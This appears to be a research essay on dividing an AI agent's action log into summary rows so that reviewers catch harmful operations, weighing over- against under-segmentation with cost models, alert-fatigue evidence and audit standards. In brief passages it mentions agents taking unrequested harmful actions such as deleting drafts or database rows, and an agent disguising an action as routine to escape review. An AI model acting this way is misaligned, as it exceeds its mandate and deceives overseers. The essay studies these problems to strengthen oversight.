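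## How can the two costs be weighed against each other?

A designer can weigh the two errors by estimating how much each harms the reviewer, then placing a boundary wherever omitting it would do more harm on average. Accuracy scores are a poor substitute because they ignore how a mistake affects the reader, and the common ones give conflicting results for the Q3 report example. If an operation could do real damage, merging it into another step is probably several times worse than adding a needless row. But every extra row makes the others a little easier to miss, so splitting helps only up to a point, which nobody has measured for agent summaries.

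### Accuracy scores give conflicting answers

The simplest method is to count mistakes. The 14-step version has eight false boundaries, and the two-step version misses four correct ones. By this count the two-step version looks twice as good, even though it hides the sharing change and the deletion.

Boundary F1 reverses the order. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the summary's boundaries that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference's boundaries that the summary includes). The 14-step version has a precision of 5/13 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.56. The two-step version has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/5, so its F1 is 0.33. The order changes because F1 depends on the number of errors per correct boundary, which is 1.6 for the 14-step version and 4 for the two-step version.

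According to the survey *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024), the most used scores in research on dividing text are F1, Pk and WindowDiff, and researchers have not agreed on how to balance the different types of error. Pk and WindowDiff both slide a window along the sequence. Pk checks whether the two ends of the window fall in the same segment, and WindowDiff counts the boundaries inside it. Both scores are the share of windows in which the summary and the reference disagree. The table applies them to the example, with window ends two events apart, and also includes three measures that Coen uses.

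| Measure | 14-step version | Two-step version | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary errors (lower is better) | 8 | 4 | Two-step |
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.33 | 14-step |
| F1 with near misses accepted (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14-step |
| Pk (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 14-step |
| WindowDiff (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.44 | Two-step |
| Purity (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 14-step |
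| Coverage (higher is better) | 0.60 | 1.00 | Two-step |

The 14-step version scores 0.96 on the lenient form of F1 because the operations are short. Coen accepts any boundary within one position of a correct one, and 12 of the 13 boundaries qualify. Pk has a similar weakness. According to *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012), Pk is known to penalize missed boundaries more than false ones, and not to penalize false ones close to a correct one. The unequal penalty suits a reviewer who fears missed boundaries, but it is a side effect of Pk's window and isn't based on an estimate of the costs.

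Purity and coverage are more useful because they measure the two errors separately. Purity falls when a step mixes events from several operations, and coverage falls when an operation is spread over several steps. Both are based on event counts, however, so a short operation has little effect on either score. If nothing else in the reference changes, merging the deletion into the email step lowers purity by only 0.10. Merging the search for the report with the correction of the figure lowers it by 0.20, although few reviewers would mind that merge.

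Coen also found that these scores depend largely on having the right number of boundaries. In one collection of chats, boundaries placed at random scored 0.66 on the lenient F1, while Coen's trained model scored 0.51. The random method had an unfair advantage because it was given the number of boundaries in each conversation's reference, even when that number was zero. Still, a developer who tunes a summarizer to maximize such a score may mostly be copying the level of detail that the annotator chose.

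### A threshold based on costs

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard way to make decisions when one kind of mistake is worse than another, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The cost can be wasted time as well as money. The best choice may be to act as if something unlikely were true. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

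For a gap between two events, let *p* be the probability that a true boundary lies there, *S* the cost of a false boundary and *M* the cost of a missed one. If the summarizer places a boundary, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*S*. If it leaves the gap empty, the expected cost is *pM*. Placing the boundary is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*S* < *pM*, or equivalently *p* > *S*/(*S* + *M*).

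Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

- If *M* equals *S*, the threshold is 0.5, and the summarizer should place a boundary when one is more likely than not.
- If *M* is 4*S*, the threshold is 0.2.
- If *M* is 49*S*, the threshold is 0.02, so even a gap with a 3% chance of being a true boundary should get one.

In the example, the 14-step version costs 8*S* and the two-step version costs 4*M*, so the 14-step version is better whenever a missed boundary costs more than twice as much as a false one. A typical OSWorld-Pro run has 8 correct boundaries and 46 other gaps. Giving every event its own row would cost 46*S*, and putting the whole run in one row would cost 8*M*, so one row per event is less bad once *M* exceeds 5.75*S*.

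A ratio of 49 follows from the costs that Turan (2026) chose for a closely related problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* studied when software should let an agent's action go ahead and when it should ask a person. Asking costs 1, whether the action is safe or should be blocked. Letting through an action that should be blocked costs 50, which is 49 more than asking. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, asking about almost everything gave the lowest total cost. Turan acknowledges that the ratio drives this result and that a less extreme one would change it.

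The rule needs a reasonably accurate *p*, and a language model's stated confidence may not be accurate enough. Elkan describes classifiers that give overly extreme probabilities but still rank cases correctly, and recommends finding the threshold by trial. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes computing the total cost at each possible threshold on examples with known answers, then choosing the threshold with the lowest total. For summaries, those examples would be logs that a person has already divided. With software like Coen's, a designer who changed their mind about the costs could adjust the threshold without scoring the gaps again.

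### Estimating the cost of a missed boundary

A missed boundary does damage only if something is wrong with the operation it hides and the reviewer would otherwise have noticed. The expected damage is therefore roughly the chance that the operation is wrong, times the harm that catching the error would prevent, times how much the missed boundary lowers the chance of catching it.

Suppose the agent deletes drafts that the user wanted in one run out of 100, and rebuilding them takes two hours, or 7,200 seconds. Suppose also that the reviewer would notice the deletion 50% of the time if it had its own row, but only 5% of the time if it were merged with the email. Merging lowers the chance of noticing by 0.45, so it adds an average of 0.01 × 7,200 × 0.45, or about 32 seconds, of rebuilding time per run.

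Merging also saves the reviewer the time of reading a row, which must be subtracted from this figure. Elkan warns that people often miscalculate such costs by measuring them from different baselines. His example is a published set of costs for bank loans, in which refusing a customer costs 1 if the customer would have repaid and 0 if not, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Similarly, a row takes time to read whether or not it belongs there. At five seconds per row, the net cost of a missed boundary is about 27 seconds and the cost of a false one is 5, so the threshold is about 0.15.

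The comparison is only as reliable as the guesses it uses, and the chance that something is wrong is especially hard to estimate. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions for harm after its safety systems had flagged them. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate is presumably much lower in ordinary sessions, which safety systems haven't flagged.

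People may also disagree about what counts as wrong. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers might differ more or less, but a single figure for *M* will not suit all of them. It will not suit every action either, since deleting something can do more damage than opening a menu.

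### Why the costs do not simply add up

Readers divide their attention among all the rows, so each extra row may make the others easier to miss. The threshold doesn't account for this because it treats each gap separately, as if eight false boundaries were exactly eight times as bad as one.

Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts a person who then investigates. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best for the alarm and the person together, because the result depends heavily on how the person responds to the alarms. Similarly, the summarizer with the most accurate boundaries may not be the one that helps reviewers catch the most problems.

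A simple invented model shows how the two costs could be compared. Suppose one operation in a run is wrong and the summary has *n* rows. If the operation has its own row, the reviewer catches it with probability 0.6 × 0.97ⁿ, so each row reduces the chance by 3%. If a merged row hides it, the chance is a tenth of that.

| Summary | Rows | Bad operation has its own row | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
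| Reference | 6 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 14-step version | 14 | Yes | 0.39 |
| Two-step version | 2 | No | 0.06 |

Over-segmentation lowers the reviewer's chance of success considerably here, but under-segmentation lowers it much more. A finely split list would need about 78 rows before the chance fell as low as it does with two merged rows. A separate row for each of the 55 events in a typical OSWorld-Pro run would still leave a chance of 0.11, about twice the chance with two merged rows. But with a row for each of the 149 events in the longest run, the chance would be less than 0.01.

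The 3% decline is a guess, though it isn't far from the fall in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, which works out at about 2.4% per prompt if it happened evenly over the first 50. The starting value of 0.6 is much higher than anything in that experiment, but changing it would alter all three results in the same proportion and leave their order intact. The other two assumptions matter more. This table shows how many rows a finely split list would need to become as bad as two merged rows, if the assumptions were different:

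| Attention lost per row | Reviewer catches merged operations a tenth as often | Reviewer catches merged operations half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 231 rows | 71 rows |
| 3% | 78 rows | 25 rows |
| 10% | 24 rows | 9 rows |

The 14-step version is worse than the two-step version in only one of the six cases, the one at the bottom right. The six-step reference is better than the two-step version in all six.

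Results from simulations of permission prompts also depend on the assumptions used. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared several policies for when to ask the user, assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. The paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the important ones, and the same is true of rows in a summary. Cutting the list from six rows to two leaves the reviewer with less to read, but the two rows show nothing important to review.

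Researchers also disagree about the shape of the decline. In Turan's model, the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, and reliability then falls steadily to a floor of 20%. If the decline starts after 25 reviews, asking about all 125 actions lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, whereas asking about 64% of the actions lets 42% through. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that people improve as they warm up and then decline. In one of its examples, accuracy rises from 80% to a peak of 95% before falling towards 50%. Neither curve comes from observing people who review agents.

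Whether splitting can become worse than merging depends on how far attention falls. In the invented model, attention eventually drops to almost nothing, so enough splitting always becomes worse. If attention never fell below a fifth of its starting level, as in Turan's model, the chance of catching an operation in its own row would never fall below 0.12. That is still twice the chance with the two-step version, so no amount of splitting would be as bad as merging.

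On the other hand, attention may decline over a whole sitting rather than reset with each summary. A reviewer who checks several runs like the Q3 report example reads 14 rows per run in the fine version and 2 in the coarse one. If every row adds to the decline, the 14-step version becomes worse than the 2-step version from the seventh run onwards.

Rows share the reader's attention, which also limits how much splitting high stakes can justify. Suppose one dangerous operation already has its own row, and splitting at a doubtful gap might give a second, equally dangerous operation its own row. Let *c* be the current chance of catching the first operation and *p* the probability that the boundary is real. Adding a row lowers the chance of catching the first by 0.03*c*. If the boundary is real, it also raises the chance of catching the second from 0.1*c* to 0.97*c*, a gain of 0.87*c*. Ignoring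 reading time, the row is worth adding only if 0.87*p* is greater than 0.03, so *p* must be above 0.034. This threshold doesn't depend on the amount of harm, which multiplies both sides, so making everything in a run more dangerous doesn't justify dividing it more finely. If ten equally dangerous operations already had their own rows, the threshold would be about 0.34.

### Is splitting the safer mistake?

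A common argument for erring towards too many steps is that readers can combine steps that were split unnecessarily, but can't recover an action that a label leaves out. Someone who sees "Started an email", "Wrote to the client" and "Sent the email" can work out that these are one operation. If the summary only says "Sent it to the client", they can't tell that the agent also deleted some drafts.

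Neuroscientists have tested a version of this argument while mapping the wiring of brains. They use software to trace nerve cells through electron-microscope images, and people then correct the result. The software can falsely split one cell into pieces or falsely merge two cells. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* reports keeping merges to a minimum and accepting more splits, because splits were easier to fix. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, report that this is a common choice, because correcting a false merge generally takes more work.

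But even quick repairs take a long time when there are many of them. In the fruit-fly nervous system that Huang and colleagues worked on, about a million moderately important fragments remained unexamined. One person can attach about 200 fragments a day, so attaching them all would have taken one person about 20 years. The researchers used software to attach 200,000 of them automatically, with an expected error rate of under 3%. That still allows for up to 6,000 wrong attachments, so automatic joining brings back some of the false merges that the splitting was meant to avoid.

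Another fly project, described in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, made the opposite choice and deliberately let its software make a modest number of false merges, because people were spending most of their time rejoining splits. The team had efficient tools for separating merged cells, and they checked the 50,000 largest segments for merges early on because merges got in the way of later work. Rejoining splits is also slow for researchers who sort electrical recordings by nerve cell. *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes* automates this step because going through all the pairs by hand would take too long.

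Fragments are easier to rejoin in an agent's summary than in brain images. Fragments of one operation are usually next to each other, so a reader of the 14-step version has only 13 boundaries to consider, and plain-language labels help. But the neuroscientists had the original images and were looking for both kinds of error. A reviewer with only a fixed list of labels can't see the underlying actions, so they can't repair a merge at all. Splitting is therefore the safer mistake in a short list whose entries can't be expanded.

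A reviewer has to notice the fragments of an operation before joining them, which is harder in a long summary. Joining them also doesn't reveal operations that are harmful only in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action.

An expandable summary also weakens the case for splitting, because a reader can undo a merge by opening the right row. In the invented model, a reviewer catches merged operations a tenth as often, which could describe someone who opens one row in ten. If the reviewer opened half the rows, a finely split list would become as bad as the two-step version at about 25 rows instead of 78. Splitting is still the safer mistake inside the rows, where extra boundaries do little harm, but at the top level the choice depends on how long the list is and how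 likely its readers are to open rows.

### What nobody has measured

No published study measures how likely a reviewer is to catch an unrequested operation in its own row, or in a merged row. Nor has anyone measured how either probability changes as a summary gets longer. These are the main numbers in the model, and without them the ratio of *M* to *S* is a guess.

Existing evaluations don't isolate how segment boundaries affect the errors people catch. Jiang and colleagues tested how well their groupings matched known tasks and whether skills derived from them helped other agents succeed, but not what a person would catch. The three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* asked people to find errors, but the displays they compared differed in much more than their boundaries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents,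 which found that the method affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than how well they corrected them, but it didn't vary the size of the steps.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether users catch them, which would work here too. To measure the effect of merging, researchers could show some reviewers an unrequested deletion in its own row and show others the same deletion inside another row, keeping the number of rows the same. To measure the effect of length, they could compare the six-row and 14-row versions of the same run, as suggested earlier.

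The two experiments would need very different numbers of people. If merging cut the chance of catching the deletion from 0.50 to 0.05, about twenty reviewers per group would probably be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a drop from 0.50 to 0.39, the model's estimate for going from 6 rows to 14, would take more than 300 per group. Studies of agent displays have typically had 8 to 14 participants, so they would probably have missed an effect of that size even if they had tested for it.

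## Should the tolerance for each error depend on how consequential the actions are?

The tolerance for merging actions should depend on their consequences, but the tolerance for splitting them mostly should not. A reviewer loses almost nothing when a row merges two searches, but can lose files when a row merges a search with a deletion. Evidence from hospitals suggests that people respond better to serious warnings when software handles them differently from minor ones, although it offers little guidance on where one step should end and the next begin. The main argument for treating every action alike is that a varying tolerance requires software to judge which actions matter, and a reviewer is there partly to catch the software's mistakes.

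### Why the limit should vary

The damage from a missed boundary grows with the harm it could hide, but a row takes about the same time to read whatever it describes. By the earlier estimate, merging the deletion in the Q3 report example with the email adds about 32 seconds of rebuilding time to an average run. Suppose the search for the report also goes wrong in one run out of 100, merging makes the error equally hard to notice, and the error wastes one minute. Merging the search then adds only about 0.3 seconds, so a separate row isn't worth the five seconds it takes to read, even if the boundary is certainly real.

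On these figures, an operation should have its own row if a mistake in it would waste more than about 19 minutes. If it went wrong only once in 1,000 runs, the threshold would be about three hours.

A summary that followed this principle could describe the example in four rows: "Prepared the report" (events 1–12), "Set sharing to anyone with the link" (13–14), "Emailed the client" (15–18) and "Deleted earlier drafts" (19–20). It misses two of the reference's five boundaries, but both separate steps in preparing the report. If the tolerance were the same everywhere, missing any other two boundaries would be just as acceptable.

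The principle depends on some actions in a run being more consequential than others. The deletion should have its own row because it matters more than the search, but raising the stakes of every action equally doesn't justify dividing the summary more finely.

### Drug alerts ranked by severity

The best evidence that ranking protects attention comes from the software doctors use to prescribe drugs, which warns them when two drugs may be harmful together. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose systems used the same service to detect interactions. Only one hospital displayed alerts differently according to their severity. The researchers used logs of 71,350 alerts from a single year to count how often prescribers complied.

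Prescribers accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with ranked alerts and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the 100% doesn't measure attention, because those alerts were hard stops that prevented the doctor from ordering both drugs. Moderate alerts give a fairer comparison, and their rates were again 29% and 10%. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected these figures.

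*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) describes how Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later moved in the opposite direction. Its old outpatient system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason for overriding a moderate alert, and showed the least severe alerts as text that didn't interrupt the doctor. In 2015 the hospital replaced it with a commercial system in which every alert interrupted the doctor and none blocked an order. Only colour, icon and label indicated severity. Nine months later, the hospital hid the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked to see them.

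| Change | Most severe alerts accepted | Moderate alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked → ranked (two hospitals, Paterno and colleagues) | 34% → 100% (forced) | 10% → 29% |
| Strongly → weakly ranked (one hospital, Wright and colleagues) | 100% (forced) → 8.4% | 29.3% → 7.5% |
| Least severe alerts shown → hidden (same hospital) | 9.1% → 12.7% | 6.9% → 9.2% |

The commercial system also warned about many more combinations, and interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Doctors were right to dismiss more of the additional warnings if these were less important, but acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, it dropped from 31.7% to 17.9%.

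Reducing the number of alerts helped only a little. Hiding the least severe ones halved the interruptions from drug interactions, but acceptance of the rest rose by less than four percentage points. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports a similar result at another medical centre, where the share of orders triggering an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0% and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. These gains are much smaller than the 19-point difference between Paterno's hospitals, although a slide headed *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* suggests that fewer interruptions explain the advantage of ranked alerts. However, doctors at the Brigham still saw 28 medication alerts of all kinds per 100 orders, down from 35, so their total fell by only a fifth. Wright and colleagues also point out that doctors who have stopped trusting alerts may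 not regain that trust when the number falls.

Showing severity only through appearance seems to do even less. In the commercial system, doctors accepted the most severe alerts barely more often than the moderate ones. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes another study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than others. Colouring the deletion's row red may therefore achieve little unless the interface also handles the deletion differently, for example by requiring a separate decision.

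A physician who accepts an alert hasn't necessarily judged it well. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of the medical records behind 382 alerts, only 28 of which were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share is probably higher elsewhere. Still, a physician who accepted every alert in that sample would have changed 354 orders for no good reason. Forced acceptance can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment. The studies by Paterno and Wright measured what physicians did with alerts, not whether patients were better off.

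These studies support treating serious items differently, but they don't test step boundaries, because each alert was already a separate item. The closest parallel to a merged row was in the Brigham's commercial system, which showed alerts together when the doctor signed the orders and allowed one click to override them all. Wright and colleagues list this as one possible reason for the fall in acceptance, but it was introduced at the same time as the weaker ranking and the later timing, so its own effect is unknown.

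### How auditors set their limits

Auditors have long dealt with the same problem. They can't pursue every small error in a company's accounts, so they concentrate on material ones, meaning errors or omissions that could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. *International Standard on Auditing 320* (IAASB, 2010) gives 5% of pre-tax profit as a possible starting point for setting a manufacturer's threshold for materiality. If the manufacturer's pre-tax profit were £10 million, the threshold would be £500,000.

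The standard requires a lower limit for classes of transactions where smaller errors could also influence decisions, and gives managers' pay and dealings with related parties as examples. Investors might not care about a £50,000 error in the cost of raw materials but could care a great deal about the same error in a director's salary. The current British edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 320* (2025), still has a section on this rule. The equivalent for an agent's summary would be a lower tolerance for merging actions in classes such as deletions, payments and access changes.

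Auditors must also consider small errors together. Ten errors of £60,000 in the same direction add up to £600,000, which exceeds the limit even though no single error does. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), auditors record every error unless it is clearly trivial, then judge the uncorrected ones both individually and in total. "Clearly trivial" is a much stricter test than "not material", and an auditor who is unsure must treat the error as not trivial. A summarizer could likewise merge only operations that are clearly routine and give doubtful ones their own rows. But this would burden readers more than it does in an audit, because they would see every extra row, while the long list of small errors in an audit goes only to auditors and managers.

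The International Accounting Standards Board's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, which sets rules for presenting accounts, says that companies can obscure material information by combining dissimilar items, separating similar ones, or surrounding it with immaterial detail. These correspond to under-segmentation, over-segmentation and the clutter that over-segmentation produces. A company must separate dissimilar items if the resulting information is material, although it may do so in the notes rather than the main statement.

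When a company combines a material item with immaterial ones, the standard suggests a label that describes the material item. Summarizers tend instead to name whatever the user asked for. If a row had to cover both the email and the deletion, the better label under this rule would be "Deleted earlier drafts after emailing the client" rather than "Sent it to the client".

Auditors routinely vary their tolerance under these standards, which shows that the approach is workable, but the standards reflect professional judgement, not measured results. Auditors can also add up errors in money, whereas agents' actions, such as changing a permission or deleting a file, have no common unit. The Financial Reporting Council recognizes a similar difficulty with errors of description, which auditors can't total but must still consider together.

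### What readers assume about the other rows

A reviewer who sees that serious operations have their own rows may conclude that everything else is safe. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar reaction to warnings on news headlines. In their first study, 5,271 people judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some saw no warnings, while others saw a "disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. The tags made people believe those six slightly less, but also made the untagged headlines, including the other false ones, seem more accurate.

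Wrong marks can also mislead people during a search. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested computer-generated prompts with participants who searched mammograms for cancer. Participants missed fewer cancers when the prompts were correct and more when they were wrong.

Making a separate row look unlike a warning helps only until readers learn the pattern, after which "Prepared the report" will itself suggest that nothing serious happened. A second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, in which 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing, suggests a better solution. Adding a "true" tag to some of the verified headlines eliminated the unwanted effect, because people no longer took a missing tag to mean that someone had checked the headline.

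A merged row could similarly state what the software had checked, as in "Prepared the report (nothing deleted, shared or sent)". The software would have to establish this from the events, because a tick that only repeated the agent's account could make matters worse, as the Magentic-UI studies suggest.

### Small actions and routine mistakes

Many small risks can add up to a large one without justifying more rows. Suppose each row takes 5 seconds to read. If one row merges 20 routine operations and each merge adds an expected loss of half a second, the total expected loss is 10 seconds. Giving each operation its own row would add 19 rows and 95 seconds of reading, so merging is still better.

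A more informative label is an easier remedy. "Renamed 340 files" shows the reviewer what the agent did and to how many files, which "Tidied the folder" does not. IFRS 18 has a similar rule for a line labelled "other" that contains only immaterial items. If the total is large enough for readers to wonder what is in it, the company must explain, for example by describing the largest item.

Some actions are harmful only in combination, such as correcting the revenue figure and then deleting the only drafts that held the old one. Neither a total nor a largest item would reveal this harm. Any rule that considers operations one at a time, such as a limit on each operation's risk, would also miss it.

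A routine step can also contain the mistake that makes a later action harmful. In the four-row version of the example, the row "Prepared the report" doesn't mention that the agent corrected the revenue figure. If the new figure is wrong, sending the report gives the client false information, but the row for the email looks normal.

The summarizer can reduce this problem by including in each consequential row the details the action depends on, such as the file, the recipient and any recent change to what was sent. "Emailed the client the report with a new revenue figure" would prompt a reader to ask the right question. The summarizer can also reconsider earlier boundaries when later events make them important. The IAASB's standard similarly requires auditors to revise their limits when they learn something that would have changed the original choice. A summary written after the run can give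 the correction its own row because the report is known to have left the company, but a summarizer working during the run may have to label the correction before anyone knows where the report is going.

Some mistakes in routine actions would still go unnoticed. The agent that ran an experiment on 20 samples instead of 2,000 did nothing that would appear on a list of dangerous actions, but its error could have undermined every later conclusion. The objection is therefore a good reason to define "routine" narrowly, but not to give every search and scroll its own row, because those rows would be no more likely to mention the sample size.

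### Whose idea of consequence?

The same action can matter to one reader and not to another. Deleting old drafts may be welcome to the person who wrote them and alarming to a lawyer who has to preserve records.

Auditors deal with this by considering what users of the accounts need as a group, rather than the effects on particular individuals, because one published set of accounts has to serve everyone. Software can summarize an agent's log differently for each reader, merging the deletion with other steps for the author and showing it separately for the lawyer. But the software needs to know what each reader cares about, and someone who has never lost a file may not think to ask for deletions. A shared minimum list of actions to show separately, which readers can lengthen but not shorten, would avoid the worst omissions.

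The context of an action matters as much as who reads the summary. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, which reports the views of an expert panel, calls ranking by severity one of the most important ways to reduce how often clinicians override alerts. It adds that the companies supplying the ratings have to assess typical situations because they lack information about the particular patient. A fixed list of dangerous agent actions has the same weakness. It might include deleting files and sending email, but deleting a temporary file that the agent created a minute earlier is harmless, and so is emailing a report to oneself.

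### When everything counts as serious

A ranking stops being useful if most items get the top rank. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital whose system produced 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, all in the "very severe" category. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Almost half of the alerts were about one combination of blood thinners, and many were false alarms because the system did not account for facts about the patient.

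Designers of agent summaries are likely to drift the same way, because people will blame them when a summary hides a deletion but seldom when it includes an extra row. Each addition to the list of serious actions seems prudent by itself, but together the additions recreate the long, undifferentiated list that the ranking was meant to replace.

Regular pruning can reverse the drift. In *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015), an expert panel reviewed the 201 most frequent interaction alerts at one medical centre and lowered the severity of 99 of them. A simpler safeguard would be to limit how many rows can receive special treatment, but a strict quota would be dangerous in a run with more serious operations than the quota allows. The quota should therefore apply only to highlighting. If the quota were ten,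 an eleventh deletion would lose its red label but keep its own row.

### The case for one uniform grain

The objections so far mostly call for a better way of ranking actions. A more fundamental objection is that summaries should divide every run at the same level of detail, without ranking actions at all.

Uniform rows are predictable. If every change to a file gets a row, a reader who sees no row about the budget knows that the agent didn't change it. Under a varying tolerance, the missing row could also mean that the software classified the change as unimportant. Uniform rows are also easier to compare. If a row always means the same thing, a manager learns something about two agents by seeing that one took 12 rows to do a job and the other took 30. To keep financial statements comparable, IFRS 18 generally requires companies to use the same presentation from one period to the next.

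A uniform grain also avoids having to judge which actions are serious. In practice, a language model with some of the same blind spots as the agent will often make that judgement. If the agent treats deleting the drafts as harmless tidying, a similar model may do the same and merge the deletion into the email, hiding it from the reviewer. An agent trying to hide an action could also try to make it look routine. In both cases, a uniform grain would keep the action in its own row.

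In the invented model from the previous section, the reviewer has a 0.50 chance of catching the bad operation in a summary with six uniform rows. With four rows, the chance is 0.53 if the software recognizes the operation as serious and gives it its own row, but only 0.05 if it doesn't. The shorter summary does better only if the software recognizes at least 93% of bad operations, so uniform rows are hard to improve on for a short run.

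In a longer run, however, if merging routine work reduced 30 uniform rows to 10, the software would need to recognize only about half of the bad operations for the shorter list to do better. Changing the assumed 3% loss of attention per row would alter these figures but not the trend. The more routine work there is to merge, the more ranking mistakes the software can make before the shorter list does worse.

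A published rule that deletions, payments, outgoing messages and changes of access always get their own rows is also predictable, which weakens the argument from predictability. Readers can infer from a missing row that no such action took place, and the rule leaves less room for judgement than an instruction to separate "important" actions. Accounting combines a fixed list with judgement, since companies normally present certain lines and add others when the summary would be less useful without them. Summaries do become harder to compare, because the number of rows no longer reflects the amount of work, but software can report that amount separately. An action's consequences can still be misjudged, which is a strong reason to allow merging only where there is good evidence that the work was routine.

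### Separate limits for merging and splitting

For consequential actions, the tolerance for merging could be stricter, so that a deletion does not share a row with an email, or the tolerance for splitting could be looser, so that a deletion could take up several rows. Nearly all the arguments for varying the tolerance support only the stricter limit on merging, since they concern operations that a reviewer might never see.

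Splitting a consequential operation can make it harder to judge. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, and the summary reads "Opened the payment form", "Entered an amount" and "Confirmed". The reviewer needs to see the payee, the sum and the fact of payment together, and "Paid £4,000 to Harlow Supplies" puts them in one row. If each fragment required approval, the reviewer might allow the first two before learning what the third would do. It is therefore wrong to assume that an extra row is equally harmful everywhere, because a false boundary inside the payment could hide the harm that a separate row was supposed to reveal.

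A stricter tolerance for merging will cause some extra splitting at the edges of consequential operations. For example, it may be unclear whether opening the sharing settings belongs with the PDF export or with the sharing change. If the threshold for splitting is set low to protect the sharing change, the summarizer may place a boundary on both sides of this step and produce an extra row, "Opened the sharing settings". This does little harm as long as the next row is still "Set sharing to anyone with the link".

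A summary that appears to split an operation may also be correct. If an agent deletes three folders and the user wanted to keep one, the deletions are three operations, because the reviewer could judge each separately. Three rows would then match the reference, even if the agent deleted all the folders with a single command. For 300 files, it would be more practical to show one row with the total and the most unusual item, and the full list underneath.

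## How can a summarizer tell which actions need their own step?

A summarizer can check whether each action is hard to undo, reaches outside the working environment, or affects money, access or other people. An action that meets any of these criteria gets its own step, and the routine work around it is grouped into shared steps. The procedure below combines ideas from several sources, and nobody has tested it as a whole. In the Q3 report example, it highlights the sharing change and the deletion but obscures the corrected figure, because an action's importance can depend on what the agent does later.

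1. Tag every event that gets a "yes" to any of the three questions.
2. Find the operation each tagged event belongs to, and place a boundary before and after it.
3. Merge the routine events between those boundaries into one row per stretch.
4. Where a row groups repeated actions, state their number and extent, as in "Deleted 2,143 files from the shared drive".
5. If the list is longer than a reviewer will read, group tagged operations of the same kind, but never merge different kinds.

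### Choosing the tags

It can be hard to tell whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The sharing setting in the example takes two clicks to switch back, but the change fails the last condition as soon as a stranger opens the link to the report.

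The summarizer therefore needs a separate question about an action's reach. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that blocks an agent's action unless it can find a way to reverse it, and assigns a reversibility score of zero to any action with an external side effect. For the third question, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) offers a starting list: money transfers, deletions, credentials, permission changes and messages to outsiders. The questions overlap, and an email to a client gets a "yes" to all three, but an action needs only one "yes" to get its own step.

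Fine distinctions are hard to apply consistently. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) had people label actions taken on phones. The first two annotators agreed only 55.5% of the time when choosing among five reversibility categories, but 95.0% of the time when rating the overall impact as minimal, moderate or significant. A summarizer can avoid many of these disagreements because it only has to decide whether or not to start a new step.

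### From tags to rows

The tagged event usually comes at the end of its operation. In the example, the tags fall on events 14, 18 and 20, when the agent selects "anyone with the link", sends the email and deletes the drafts. A summarizer that cut just before and after each tagged event would separate writing the email from sending it. It has to find where each operation began, so it still needs ordinary segmentation, with its usual errors, but only around the tagged operations.

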